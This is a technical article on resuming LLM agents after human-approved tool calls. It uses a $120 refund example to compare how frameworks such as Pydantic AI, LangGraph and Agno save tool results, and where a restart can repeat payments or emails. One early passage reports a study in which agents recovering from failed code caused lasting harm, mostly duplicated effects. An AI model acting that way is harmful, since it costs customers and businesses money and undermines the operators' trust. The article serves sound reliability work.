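# Resuming an interrupted LLM agent after approved actions have already run

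## How an approved action is carried out, and where the run can stop

A large language model (LLM) only produces text. To have one issue a refund or send an email, developers put it inside a program that reads the model's requests and acts on them. The model and the program together make up an LLM agent. Many agents stop before a risky action so that a person can approve it. After approval, the program can carry out the action but fail before the model produces its next reply. A person or automatic retry code then restarts the agent. If the agent repeats the action, a customer may get the same refund twice.

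Agents sometimes handle half-finished work badly. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs of ten models on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, in which a block of code had failed after some of its changes took effect. In 30 of the 143 failures whose outcome they could determine, the recovery did lasting harm, a weighted estimate of 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The same kind of mistake can happen when an agent resumes after an approval, but the rate may differ because the agents in the study were rewriting their own failed code and carrying on.

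### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle that an agent runs through:

1. The program sends the model the message history, which is the ordered list of prompts, model replies, tool calls and tool results so far. With it go descriptions of the functions, or tools, on offer.
2. The model replies. If the task needs an action, the reply contains one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and it has an identifier, the tool call ID.
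3. The program runs the function.
4. The program adds a tool result to the message history: a message that reports what the call returned, under the same tool call ID.
5. The program sends the longer history to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

The model has no part in step 3. Its only information about the outside world is the history, which the program sends again with each call. If the program refunds a customer but the tool result never reaches the history, nothing in the model's input shows that the refund happened.

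Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer's program never handles their results. The rest of this discussion covers functions that the developer's program runs, since those are the ones that usually move money or send mail.

### The approval pause and order 4417

Suppose a customer paid $300 for order 4417 and returned one item worth $120. The model replies with two tool calls: call_a, to refund $120 on the order, and call_b, to send an email confirming the refund. The developer requires a person's approval for both functions, so the loop has to halt between steps 2 and 3.

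In Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, the run simply ends there. As Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* explains, the program gets back a list of pending calls, each with the function's name, the arguments and the tool call ID. It shows them to a person and collects the decisions. Then it starts a new run, passing in the old message history and an approval map, which is a table from tool call IDs to decisions. For order 4417 the map is short:

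```json
{
  "call_a": true,
  "call_b": true
}
```

An entry can also be a denial, with an optional message for the model, or an approval with changed arguments, if the person would rather refund $100. Pydantic also lets a function in the same process supply the decisions, so the run continues without ending. That function can wait for an approver outside the process. By default the program keeps running while it waits, but a few supported platforms record the wait and suspend the run until the decision arrives.

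Other products pause similarly. Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a conversation that stops before the calls run so a user or another system can approve or deny each one. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, ends the run with an "interrupt" and requires the next run to answer all open interrupts together.

For each approved call, AG-UI keeps separate records of the model's proposal, the person's decision and the outcome of the execution. This separation matters after a crash because an approval map holds only decisions, so it can't show whether an approved action, such as a refund, has already run. The message history doesn't make up for a lost map, because approvals have no entry of their own in the history that Pydantic prints for a resumed run. That history lists tool calls, then their results, and shows a refused call as a result with the outcome "denied".

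After receiving both approvals, the program runs the two functions. The payment service refunds $120 and the mail service sends the message. The program then adds the two tool results to the history and sends it to the model for a closing reply, but the model's provider returns HTTP 503.

According to http.dev's *503 Service Unavailable*, that status code means that a server temporarily cannot fulfil a request, for example because it is overloaded or rebooting. Here, the request to the model failed. The refund and the email went through other services that had already answered, so the 503 did not affect them. But a developer who sees a failed run may well restart it from the approvals, and if the program then runs both functions again, the customer receives $240 and two emails.

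The payment service may not prevent a repeated refund if the refund is partial. Stripe's *Create a refund* allows several partial refunds on one charge until nothing is left, and returns an error for anything beyond that. On the $300 order, a second refund of $120 would go through, leaving $60, so a third would fail. If the order had cost exactly $120, the service would have rejected the second refund.

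### Five failure points

A run can stop at five points between the approval and the model's next complete reply. The table shows the refund, call_a, at each point.

| Failure point | Has the refund happened? | On record after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved but not started | No | The tool call and, if the caller stored it, the approval. No tool result. |
| 2. Request sent, no answer received | Unclear: it may have happened, may never happen, or may still be in progress | The tool call and any stored approval, perhaps with a note that the action began. No tool result. |
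| 3. Action done, result not saved | Yes | The tool call and any stored approval, perhaps with a note that the action began. No tool result. |
| 4. Result saved, next model request failed | Yes | The tool call, any stored approval and the tool result. No model reply after it. |
| 5. Model reply partly streamed | Yes | The tool call, any stored approval, the tool result and at most a fragment of the reply. |

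Streaming, in the last row, means the provider sends the reply piece by piece as the model generates it. If the connection drops partway through, a clerk may already have read "I have refunded" on the screen, even though there is no complete reply to save.

The 503 on order 4417 is failure point 4 if the program saved both tool results before it called the model. If the results were only in memory and the process died with the error, they are lost, and the disk holds the same state as after failure point 3. The same error message can therefore appear in either case, depending on when the framework saves tool results.

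The two calls can also stop at different points. If the program saves the refund's result and then loses its connection to the mail server, call_a is on record and call_b is at failure point 2. Mixed states like this are normal even without a crash. In Pydantic's example, the model requests three file operations in one reply. One needs no approval, so the program runs it at once, and its result is already in the history while the other two wait for a person to approve them.

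Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected faults into a test agent's runs at moments close to these. The faults included a crash before the action had any effect, a lost or delayed response after the effect, and a crash after the effect but before the agent's own log recorded it. The agent acted on a small database that Xu controlled, with no real payment or mail service, so Xu could keep a separate, reliable count of what had actually happened, which an operator facing a real failure does not have.

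### Why failure points 2 and 3 look alike

At failure point 2, the program has sent the refund request but received no reply. At failure point 3, the payment service has confirmed the refund, but the program stops before it saves the confirmation. The difference existed only in the process's memory, so after a restart the disk holds an approved call_a with no tool result in both cases.

Failure point 1 leaves the same gap unless the program saves a note before each action begins. If the program always does this and an approved action has no note, the action never started. If the action has a note but no result, the agent's records cannot show whether it took effect, because the process could have died between saving the note and sending the request.

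Even a program that never crashes can land in this position. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in a sandbox of simulated services and gives the ambiguity a precise form. Two hidden outcomes are "observation-equivalent" if they produce the same response with the same probability, and if every look at the service returns the same thing until the effect becomes visible. A timeout is equivalent in this sense across three outcomes:

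- the request never ran;
- it ran and the answer got lost;
- it is still in progress and will take effect later.

The response to a timed-out change did not indicate whether the change had taken effect, and the agents' behaviour reflected this. Li compared 136 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the change had taken effect. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for pairs of independent runs of an identical situation.

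Other errors leave less doubt about whether a request ran. Li's sandbox is built so that a 503 from a service means the request did not run, and agents created duplicates in only 0.4% of the episodes with explicit errors of that sort. A real service may return a 503 even when the request did run. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, leaves the handling of a 503 to each service's documentation.

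Better record-keeping inside the agent does not remove the ambiguity either. One version of Xu's agent kept a durable log and had protection against duplicates, but did not query the target after a crash. It repeated nothing, but all 100 crashes known to have happened after an effect stayed ambiguous. According to Xu, retrying may apply the change twice, assuming success may hide the fact that the change never happened, and stopping leaves everyone unsure whether it did. The payment service has the missing information, so someone has to check there.

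### Side effects, idempotency and delivery guarantees

A side effect is a change that a tool makes outside the agent. Issuing the refund and sending the email each have one. Looking up order 4417 has no significant side effect, so a restarted program can safely repeat the lookup.

Repeating an operation can do damage unless it is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Jena and colleagues classify GET, PUT and DELETE web requests, which read, replace and remove something, as idempotent, but not POST or PATCH. In their example, a POST request times out, and the client has no way to determine whether the server did the work or whether it is safe to try again. Creating a refund is a POST request, so repeating it could do damage.

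Whether an instruction is safe to repeat can depend on its wording. Running "Refund $120" twice refunds $240, while running "Bring the total refunded on this order to $120" twice leaves the total at $120. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a similar guard, in which the request includes the app's figure for how much the customer has already received, and the server refuses the request if that figure is wrong. The first refund request on order 4417 would give the figure as $0. An accidental copy would also give $0, but the true figure would by then be $120, so the server would return an error.

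Many payment services instead accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the program sends with the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the service recognises a retry by its key and avoids creating a second object.

Email is harder to handle because no balance limits repeated sends, and each send puts another message in the customer's inbox. In Li's sandbox, sending mail is both non-idempotent and irreversible.

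Engineers describe what a system promises about repeats in three phrases, which Confluent defines for messages passing through the data-streaming system Apache Kafka. They carry over to the refund if *n* stands for the number of times the $120 actually goes out:

- At most once means *n* ≤ 1. The customer never gets $240 but may get nothing.
- At least once means *n* ≥ 1. The customer gets the money, possibly more than once.
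- Exactly once means *n* = 1.

The choice between the first two can depend on whether the service waits to record a step's start before running it. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* covers a service that records the steps of a program so that a restart can skip the finished ones. In at-least-once mode, the service starts saving a record that the step has started, but runs the step without waiting for the save to finish. After an interruption, it runs the step again. In at-most-once mode, it runs the step only after the record is saved. After an interruption, it raises an error instead of trying again.

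If the program crashes just after the payment service has paid out, the customer receives $240 under at-least-once execution, unless a guard catches the repeat. Under at-most-once execution, the customer keeps the correct $120, and the program raises an error for someone to investigate. If the crash instead comes after the start is recorded but before the request is sent, at-least-once execution pays the $120 on the second try. At-most-once execution raises the same error, but the customer has received nothing.

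AWS recommends at-most-once execution for charging a card, but warns that the limit applies to each attempt separately, so a developer must also switch off automatic retries. Together, these settings prevent a second charge, but the step never runs if the crash comes before the request is sent, so AWS's claim that they guarantee exactly one run is too strong.

Temporal's *Activity Definition* is more careful on this point. It documents a workflow engine, which is software that runs multi-step programs and records each step. With retries on, Temporal guarantees that the engine will *observe* a step as completed exactly once, but warns that the step may execute several times. In its example, which is failure point 3, a worker process finishes a payment and crashes just before reporting it, so the engine schedules the payment again. The customer would then be charged twice, although the engine's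 record would show only one completed step.

What matters in a refund is whether the money moved. In *Resume Means Resume*, a study of how agent frameworks resume interrupted runs, Khan (2026) therefore defines "exactly once" in terms of outside effects, so an effect still counts as having happened if its acknowledgement was lost. Khan divides the guarantee into two requirements, that the effect never happens more than once and that the run eventually finishes. A program that gives up after every crash meets only the first requirement.

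Li's count is even stricter because it includes duplicates that someone later reverses. If a clerk notices the $240 and takes $120 back, the books for order 4417 balance again, but the customer has received two refunds, a correction and at least two emails.

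## How agent frameworks save tool results in the message history

Whether the two tool results for order 4417 are still there after the 503 depends on when the framework wrote them and where.

Whether tool results survive also depends on how the run ended. If the model request raises an error, the program is still running, and an error handler can save what is in memory. If the operating system kills the process or the machine loses power, no handler runs, and only data already written to disk or a database remains. Some designs handle errors well but still lose everything when the process is killed.

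### From approval to the next model request

Glama, a directory of tool servers for agents, hosts a copy of an older version of Pydantic AI's source code. In that version, order 4417 goes through these steps:

1. The first run ends at the approval pause and returns a `DeferredToolRequests` object that lists call_a and call_b. The caller stores the message history, whose last entry is the model's reply.
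2. Once the clerk has approved both, the caller starts a new run with the stored history and a `DeferredToolResults` object, which contains the approval map.
3. The framework copies the history into a list of its own, finds the latest model reply and matches the decisions to its calls. It raises an error if they don't fit, and it skips calls whose results are already in the history.
4. It runs both functions without contacting the model first. Normally they run at the same time.
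5. Once both have returned, it puts the two tool results into a new request message. (In Pydantic AI, a "request" is a message to the model and a "response" is a message from it.)
6. It appends that message to its list, and only then sends the list to the model.
7. When the complete reply arrives, it appends the reply.

The current version also appends a request before sending it, according to Pydantic's *Step Persistence*. So the results are already in the run's history when the provider answers with a 503. The caller's stored copy, however, hasn't changed since the pause:

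| Moment | The run's own list | The caller's stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| The new run starts | 2 messages: the clerk's prompt and the reply with both calls | The same 2 |
| Both functions have returned | 2 messages, with the results still in a temporary variable | 2 |
| The model request goes out | 3 messages, ending in the tool results | 2 |
| The 503 arrives | 3 | 2 |
| The process exits | Gone | 2 |

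Developers usually get the longer history from the run's result object, but a run that raises an error doesn't return one. For chat applications, Pydantic's *Messages and chat history* recommends the common pattern of loading the stored conversation, passing it to the run, and storing the new version once the run finishes. If the developer does only this, the stored conversation still ends in two tool calls without results after the 503 error. The refund appears never to have run, and the old approval map still matches those calls.

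A usage limit can cause this even without an outage. In the older source, the framework checks its usage limits just after step 6's append and before it contacts the provider. Pydantic allows 50 model requests by default, and a run that continues a stored `Conversation` object adds to the count from earlier runs. In a long conversation, the approved functions can therefore run and the next model request can then hit the limit. Retrying produces the same error, so retry code that starts from the approvals could issue another refund each time.

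An error slightly earlier is worse because the tool results never enter the history, even in memory. Before the older version builds the message in step 5, it works out the agent's instructions, which may involve calling a function the developer wrote. That function could raise an error if, for example, it reads from a database that is down.

If the reply breaks off during streaming (failure point 5), the older version leaves the message list as it was after step 6, because it appends a streamed reply only once the last piece has arrived. The tool results are still the last message, and the list doesn't include the partial reply that the clerk read on the screen.

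### Reading the history of a failed run

Pydantic AI has a tool for reaching the run's list when there is no result object. `capture_run_messages` is a Python context manager, which means that it wraps a block of code and does some work at the start and end. The first run inside the block uses the block's list as its own history, so the developer can still read that list after an error:

```python
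with capture_run_messages() as captured:
    try:
        result = agent.run_sync(
            message_history=stored_history,
            deferred_tool_results=decisions,
        )
    except Exception:
        save_history(captured)
        raise
```

Here `save_history` stands for the developer's own code that writes to disk. After the 503, `captured` contains all three messages, and the handler saves them before it passes the error on.

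If the run that pauses for approval and the run that resumes share a block, the list covers only the first run, so it ends at the pause and contains neither result. In the older source, nesting a second block inside the first doesn't help, because the inner block reuses the outer block's list. The resumed run needs its own block, outside any block that an earlier run has used.

The captured list can also omit messages. Developers can add a history processor, a function that trims or rewrites the history before each model request. In the older source, its output replaces the contents of the list. A processor that keeps only the last five messages would keep the results for order 4417, because they come last, but it could drop the record of a refund from earlier in the conversation.

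Nothing here helps if something kills the process, since the list exists only in memory until the handler saves it.

### One of several calls raises an exception

Suppose the refund succeeds, but the email function loses its connection to the mail server and raises an exception. The older version gathers results as the calls finish, but moves them into the new message only after every call has returned. The exception ends the run before that happens, so the refund's result is lost and call_a is at failure point 3, even though the payment service returned a valid response. Running the functions one after another doesn't prevent this, because the older version still moves the results only at the end.

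The older version also doesn't cancel the other calls when one of them raises an exception. If the refund function fails and the process stays alive, the email can still go out after the run has reported an error, and the customer could receive confirmation of a refund that never happened.

When a run fails, the current version of Pydantic saves more of the message history, including the results of any finished calls. The refund's result is therefore still available after the mail server drops the connection. Pydantic marks each request as "complete" or "interrupted", and a crash while tools are running can leave a final request marked "interrupted".

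That leaves the email call without a result, and model providers reject a history in which a tool call has no result. Before the next request, Pydantic AI adds a placeholder result with a message that the call was interrupted before it produced a result. The message doesn't show whether the email was sent. The placeholder also has a flag that the developer's recovery code can check to distinguish it from a real result.

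Pydantic's documentation leaves some doubt about whether the email function could run again. According to Pydantic, the framework never runs the unanswered calls that go with an interrupted request. But Pydantic also warns that resuming an interrupted snapshot without a new prompt runs the pending calls again, and it makes no exception for batches in which some calls had finished. Developers should test this on the version they use and, until then, assume the email could be sent again.

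They can also save each result without waiting for the whole batch. Pydantic AI emits a `FunctionToolResultEvent` for each finished call, containing the tool result and its tool call ID. In the older source, this event arrives as soon as the call finishes. A program that listens for it can write the refund's result to disk while the email is still in progress, so the result is unsaved only for the short time between the payment service's response and the write.

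### Writing the results before contacting the model

Pydantic's `StepPersistence` add-on automatically saves a snapshot of the message history after each batch of tool calls in which all calls returned. The snapshot includes the new results and is saved before the next model request. If the process dies during that request, the refund and the email are both in the saved history. If the request fails with an error instead, the add-on saves the history again and labels it "complete", because every call has a result.

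This protection depends on where the framework saves the snapshots. The default store is in memory and is lost when the process ends, so the developer has to choose files or a database.

Each snapshot covers a whole batch of tool calls, so if the agent is killed while the email is still being sent, a refund that has already finished may have no saved result. To handle such cases, the add-on keeps a separate ledger that records each tool call as "started", "completed" or "failed". If a call has a "started" entry and no later one, Pydantic treats it as a call that may or may not have taken effect.

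The ledger is easy to misread in two situations:

- **The process dies during the email.** The ledger has call_a as "completed" and call_b as "started". The function that lists unresolved calls returns only call_b, although the refund's result is missing from the history too. A developer who checks only that list could miss the refund.
- **The refund request times out.** If the refund function raises an exception, the ledger records the call as "failed" and it doesn't appear among the unresolved calls. The money may still have moved.

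For payments, someone should also check the completed and failed entries. The optional `capture_frontier` setting makes the add-on save the model's proposed calls and their arguments before the functions run. After a kill at failure points 1 to 3, the developer can then at least see what the agent was about to do.

Agno, another Python agent framework, also saves at both moments. With the setting `checkpoint="tool-batch"`, it runs a checkpoint step after each batch of tool calls. When an error ends the run, it writes the messages in progress to the agent's database.

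Agno's *Tool error persistence* script tests two failures. In the first, a tool raises an ordinary Python error. Agno turns the error into a tool message, runs the checkpoint step, and lets the model continue. In the second, the script supplies an invalid API key so that the model request fails. Saving on error keeps the system and user messages in the failed run's database record, which would otherwise have an empty message list. The script then restores the key and continues the failed run under the same run ID.

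The model fails in this script before any tool has run, so the script doesn't test the order 4417 case. Judging by the design, the refund's result would already be in the database when the 503 occurs, because the batch checkpoint comes before the next model request. A developer who relies on this for payments should test that case too.

Agno's handling of tool errors creates another risk. If the refund function times out and raises an error, the model gets an error message and continues. It may well call the refund function again, and if refunds need approval, the clerk would see what looks like a new request.

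### State objects and unsent results

OpenAI's Agents SDK represents a paused run as an object called `RunState`. The caller can store it, add the person's decisions and resume the run from it. But a copy stored at the pause can't contain the functions' results, because the functions hadn't run yet. If the caller replaces that copy only after a successful run, a 503 error leaves the same misleading record as in Pydantic AI, with two calls, no results, and approvals that still match the calls.

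The SDK also offers sessions, which store the message history so the caller doesn't have to pass it in each time. A session helps at failure point 4 only if it saves the tool results before the model request or when the request fails. Developers can check this by approving a call to a harmless tool, making the next model request fail, and reading what the session contains.

The agent toolkit from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, keeps tool results that have not yet been sent to the model in a separate list in its conversation state. In Pydantic AI, a reader has to infer that results are unsent when no model reply follows them in the history.

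The separate list is useful when only some calls in a batch need approval. If a model's reply includes calls for both an order lookup and a refund, the framework has to store the lookup's result until the clerk decides on the refund.

After a failed model request, an entry in the list is direct evidence that a call has run. To have this evidence after a restart, the program has to save the state once the functions return. It also has to keep each entry until the result is in the saved message history, because clearing the list earlier would lose the evidence if the program then crashed.

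### When the browser holds the history

TanStack AI is a toolkit for building chat applications. It lets the browser hold the conversation and send it to the server with each new message. When it does, the browser's copy includes only what the server sent back successfully. The next request can include the refund's result if that result reached the browser before the 503. If the clerk's connection dropped before the result arrived, the browser still shows the refund as pending, and a server that stores nothing can't correct it.

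The user also controls the browser. Pydantic AI's server components rebuild each run from the history in the request, and Pydantic warns that a client can therefore send fake tool calls and approvals. A client could also leave out a refund that had already been issued. For high-stakes actions, Pydantic suggests storing paused runs on the server and resuming them with the server's own record of the decisions.

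TanStack provides an optional server-side store that always holds the messages and can also hold pending approvals and a status for each run, such as "interrupted", "completed" or "failed". An older edition of TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)* explains that the server saves the messages and the new approval requests when a run pauses, and closes the run's record when the run finishes or fails. A "failed" status isn't enough to recover from, because a run can fail at any of the five failure points. The developer also needs to confirm that the stored messages include the tool results.

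The current version of TanStack merges the browser's messages into the stored conversation by message ID and then saves the full list, so an out-of-date browser copy should not erase a result the server has already stored. A separate TanStack feature replays a live stream when a browser reconnects. This helps if the clerk's connection drops, but it can't supply a model reply that never arrived.

### Comparison of the designs

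The table assumes that both functions have returned and the next model request is under way, because the designs differ most at that point. At failure points 1 to 3, no design has a saved result.

| Design | Who holds the record | When it writes the tool results | If the model request fails (points 4 and 5) | If the process dies during the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI, storing only finished runs | The caller | After a successful run | Results lost | Results lost |
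| Pydantic AI with `capture_run_messages` | The caller | In the error handler | Results kept | Results lost |
| Pydantic AI with `StepPersistence` | A store that the developer chooses | After each complete batch, before the model request | Results kept | Results kept, unless the store is in memory |
| OpenAI `RunState`, stored at the pause | The caller | Not in that copy | Results lost | Results lost |
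| OpenAI session | The session's store | Needs testing on the version in use | Kept only if the session saves before the request or on error | Kept only if the session saves before the request |
| OpenRouter conversation state | The application's store | When the program saves the state | Kept if that save comes before the request or on error | Kept if that save comes before the request |
| Agno with batch checkpoints | The agent's database | After each batch, and again on error | Results kept, by design | Results kept, by design |
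| TanStack AI, browser only | The browser | When the server's stream delivers them | Kept if they reached the browser | Kept if they reached the browser |
| TanStack AI with a server store | The server's store | Needs testing for failed runs | Kept only if the store saved them | Kept only if the store saved them before the request |

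## How graph checkpoints save progress, and what runs again on resumption

LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, saves the message history as part of a wider record of the agent's progress. If the model's provider returns a 503 error, LangGraph can usually repeat the model request without repeating the refund. But it always resumes from the start of a block of code. If a developer puts the refund and a later approval in the same block, resuming after the approval runs the refund again, even when nothing has failed.

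### Nodes, steps, threads and checkpoints

In LangGraph, an agent is a graph whose nodes are ordinary functions and whose edges determine which node runs next. Each node reads a shared state, which normally includes the message history, and returns updates to it. A simple agent has one node that calls the model and another that runs the tool calls in the model's reply.

According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the framework runs nodes in rounds called super-steps, and nodes due at the same time share a round. At the end of each round, a component called a checkpointer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state together with the names of the nodes due next. The checkpoints of one conversation form a thread, which the caller selects by its thread ID. A thread with a new ID starts with an empty state.

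Suppose the tool node for order 4417 has finished and the checkpointer has saved its output. The latest checkpoint contains both tool results and lists the model node as next. If the provider then returns a 503, the caller can run the graph again with the same thread ID and `None` as the input. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends this for provider outages. The model node runs again with both results in its input, and the caller doesn't pass in any approvals. Before resuming, a developer can call `get_state` to check that both results were saved and that the model node is next.

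This works because the functions and the model request are in different nodes. If one node did both, LangGraph would rerun that node from the start after the 503 and issue the refund again.

### Why a node restarts after an approval

To ask for approval, a node calls `interrupt()` with a question for the clerk. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, this call pauses the run by raising an exception. The exception ends the node's function. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state and returns the question to the caller. The caller later passes the clerk's answer as `Command(resume=...)`.

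By then the function has ended, so LangGraph calls it again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of pausing. Any code before the `interrupt()` has now run twice.

Suppose the clerk approves the refund and the email one after the other, and a single node handles both:

```python
def handle_return(state):
    if interrupt("Refund $120 on order 4417?"):
        issue_refund(order=4417, amount=120)
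    if interrupt("Email the customer to confirm?"):
        send_email(order=4417)
    return {"status": "done"}
```

The alternative is to give each action its own node:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    if interrupt("Refund $120 on order 4417?"):
        issue_refund(order=4417, amount=120)
    return {"refund": "handled"}

def email_node(state):
    if interrupt("Email the customer to confirm?"):
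        send_email(order=4417)
    return {"email": "handled"}
```

| Event | One node | Refunds | Two nodes | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches this part of the graph | `handle_return` asks about the refund | 0 | `refund_node` asks about the refund | 0 |
| The clerk approves the refund | `handle_return` restarts, refunds $120 and asks about the email | 1 | `refund_node` restarts, refunds $120 and finishes; `email_node` asks about the email | 1 |
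| The clerk approves the email | `handle_return` restarts, refunds $120 again and sends the email | 2 | `email_node` restarts and sends the email | 1 |

With one node, the customer receives $240, although the clerk approved the refund once and no request failed. On the last restart, LangGraph supplies the stored answer to the first question, so the node issues the second refund without asking anyone. Declining the email wouldn't prevent this, because the refund comes before that question.

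LangChain advises developers to put side effects after `interrupt()`, and states in a sample code comment that they will then run only once. The refund in `handle_return` does come after its own approval, but this placement ensures a single run only if the node has no later `interrupt()` and nothing stops the node before it finishes.

The same problem could arise in code based on LangChain's email tool example, where the tool function itself calls `interrupt()` and one node runs all the tool calls from the model's reply in a loop. The example has only one tool, but if a developer added a refund tool built the same way, call_a would issue the refund, call_b would pause the node, and approving call_b would issue the refund again.

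Rerunning code can also change an action after the clerk has approved it. Suppose a node calls the model to calculate a refund, shows the clerk the figure, and pays after approval. When the node restarts, it calls the model again, and the model may return $150 instead of $120. The node then pays $150, although the clerk approved $120. Putting the model call in an earlier node prevents this, because the checkpoint saves the first figure.

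LangChain also warns against using a loop inside a node to repeat a question until the answer is valid. The first resumption replays one pass through the loop, the second replays two, and so on. By LangChain's own counts, the total grows quadratically, although LangChain calls the growth exponential. Ten resumptions replay 55 passes, which is too many if the loop contains a payment. LangChain suggests instead asking once, saving any error message in the state, and having an edge lead back to the node for another attempt.

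Developers have run into the restart rule. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Anthony described duplicate log lines and nodes whose preparatory work was meant to run only once. Anthony asked whether a node could detect that LangGraph was resuming it. Another forum user replied that no supported way exists and called the restart "the contract". LangGraph sets an internal flag when it resumes a node, but it also sets that flag when it retries a failed node.

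The reply suggested splitting the node or, failing that, writing a marker to the state so the node can skip the work when it runs again. The marker is unlikely to work inside a single node, because LangGraph saves a node's updates when the node finishes, and `interrupt()` ends the function before it can return any. The marker would have to come from an earlier node or be stored in an outside database. Anthony's team planned to start with separate nodes.

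### Matching the clerk's answers to questions

When a node contains several interrupts, LangGraph keeps a list of the answers given so far. On each restart, the first `interrupt()` call gets the first answer, the second call gets the second, and so on. LangGraph matches answers to calls only by position, so it doesn't check that the question is the same as before.

When a node restarts, LangGraph can apply one person's answer to a question meant for another. Suppose a node asks a manager to override the daily refund limit, but only if the shop has reached it, and then asks a clerk to approve the refund. On the first run the shop is below the limit, so the node's first question is "Refund $120?" While the clerk is deciding, other refunds take the shop over the limit. The clerk says yes and the node restarts, but its first question is now the override request, and LangGraph uses the clerk's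 "yes" to answer it. The node then asks the clerk about the $120 again. The clerk may take the repeated question for a glitch, and the manager has not been asked about the override.

LangChain therefore tells developers to keep interrupts in the same order and never skip one conditionally. Putting the two questions in separate nodes avoids the problem, since each node has its own list.

Several nodes can also pause at the same time. If `refund_node` and `email_node` run in the same super-step, the caller receives two questions, each with an interrupt ID, and can answer both at once:

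```python
Command(resume={
    refund_interrupt_id: True,
    email_interrupt_id: True,
})
```

This resembles an approval map, but its keys are interrupt IDs instead of tool call IDs. An interrupt can carry any JSON-serializable data, so a developer can include the tool call ID with the question. The records will then show that a particular "yes" was for call_a.

### Saving part of a step

Suppose the clerk approves both actions, the refund goes through, and `email_node` loses its connection to the mail server. The super-step hasn't finished, so it has no full checkpoint yet. But LangGraph saves each node's output as soon as that node finishes, and LangChain calls these saved outputs pending writes. On resumption, LangGraph reuses the output of `refund_node` and runs only `email_node`. The older version of Pydantic AI would have lost the refund's result here.

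Pending writes contain no information about the failed node. The email is at failure point 2, so running `email_node` again may send a second one.

Within a single node, a developer can get similar protection from tasks. A task is a function whose result LangGraph saves separately:

```python
@task
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    return payments.refund(order, amount)
```

If `handle_return` calls this version and waits for its result, the second approval still restarts the node, but LangGraph returns the saved result without calling the payment service, so the customer receives $120. This requires a working checkpointer. LangChain's Agent Server replaces the developer's checkpointer with its own, so a developer who plans to deploy there should first test that the server reuses the saved result of a harmless task.

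LangGraph uses tasks and checkpoints for durable execution, which means that a program records each finished step and reuses the result after a crash. LangGraph resumes only from the start of a node, or of the whole workflow if the developer wrote it as a single function, although LangChain's general definition of durable execution is that a program resumes "exactly where it left off". It then reuses the results of finished tasks and runs any unfinished task again. A crash at failure point 3 therefore still leads to a second refund. LangChain tells developers to use idempotency keys or to check for an existing result.

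### Durability modes and process crashes

The caller chooses a durability mode for each run, which determines when LangGraph writes its checkpoints. `exit` is the fastest mode and saves the least, while `sync` makes the run wait for every save. The table shows what a crash loses after the payment service has paid the $120. In this example, the refund has its own node, without tasks, and the model request comes next.

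| Mode | When LangGraph saves | Process dies before the refund node finishes | Process dies during the model request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person | The refund's result | Everything since the last pause, including the refund's result |
| `async` | While the next step runs | The refund's result | Usually only the unfinished reply; also the refund's result if the save was incomplete |
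| `sync` | Before the next step starts | The refund's result | Only the unfinished reply |

In `exit` mode, a 503 does no harm as long as the process stays alive until the run ends, because LangGraph saves the state when a run ends with an error. If the machine loses power instead, the latest checkpoint is from the approval pause. It shows the refund as still waiting for a decision, so a clerk who approves it issues a second $120 refund.

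The risk in `async` mode is small because a model request usually takes much longer than a database write. For payments, removing that risk is still worth the small delay that `sync` adds.

No mode protects the refund's result before the node finishes (failure point 3), because LangGraph has nothing to save until then. A developer can shorten this unprotected period by having the node return as soon as the payment service answers and leaving any slow work to the next node. The mode also makes no difference if the checkpointer keeps its data in memory, as `InMemorySaver` does in many of LangChain's examples. LangChain also offers checkpointers that write to SQLite or Postgres.

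Many shutdowns are planned, such as when a company installs a new version of its agent. LangGraph 1.2 and later has a `request_drain()` function for these, which lets the current super-step finish, saves a checkpoint and stops the run. It doesn't interrupt a payment in progress, so the hosting platform has to allow enough time for the super-step to finish before killing the process. Cancelling a run from outside is riskier. A reply to CxyZyr's forum question, *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, warned that if a run is stopped at an arbitrary moment, LangGraph would lose the current node's unsaved output and run that node again.

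Choosing the wrong checkpoint can also repeat a refund. LangGraph lets a caller replay a thread from an older checkpoint, which is useful for debugging, but every later node runs again, including calls to outside services. Later interrupts also repeat, but they guard against a second refund only if the replay includes the approval step. If one node requests approval and the next issues the refund, replaying from the checkpoint between them refunds another $120 without a new approval. After a failure, the caller should leave out the checkpoint ID so that LangGraph loads the latest checkpoint.

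### Snapshots in LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex, another agent framework, builds workflows from steps that pass events to each other. According to its *Writing durable workflows*, a finished step doesn't run again after a restart, but a step in progress restarts from the beginning. The framework has no built-in checkpointer, so the developer writes a loop that listens for finished steps, converts the workflow's state to a dictionary and stores it.

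In the documentation's example, a workflow looks up extra information for 100 items, eight at a time, and the process dies after 60. On resumption, the workflow keeps the 60 finished items but reruns up to eight that were in progress. LlamaIndex describes this as wasted computation rather than wrong output, which is fair for lookups. If the items were refunds, the workflow could refund up to eight customers twice.

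LlamaIndex suggests limiting how often a busy workflow saves its state, but a crash then repeats everything since the last save. For refunds, the developer should save after every step. Even then, the next step may already be running when the save happens, as in LangGraph's `async` mode. A save can also fail if the state includes something that can't be converted to JSON, such as an open connection. LlamaIndex also works with DBOS, which records the steps in a database without needing a loop to save the state.

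### Resume and rewind in Google's ADK

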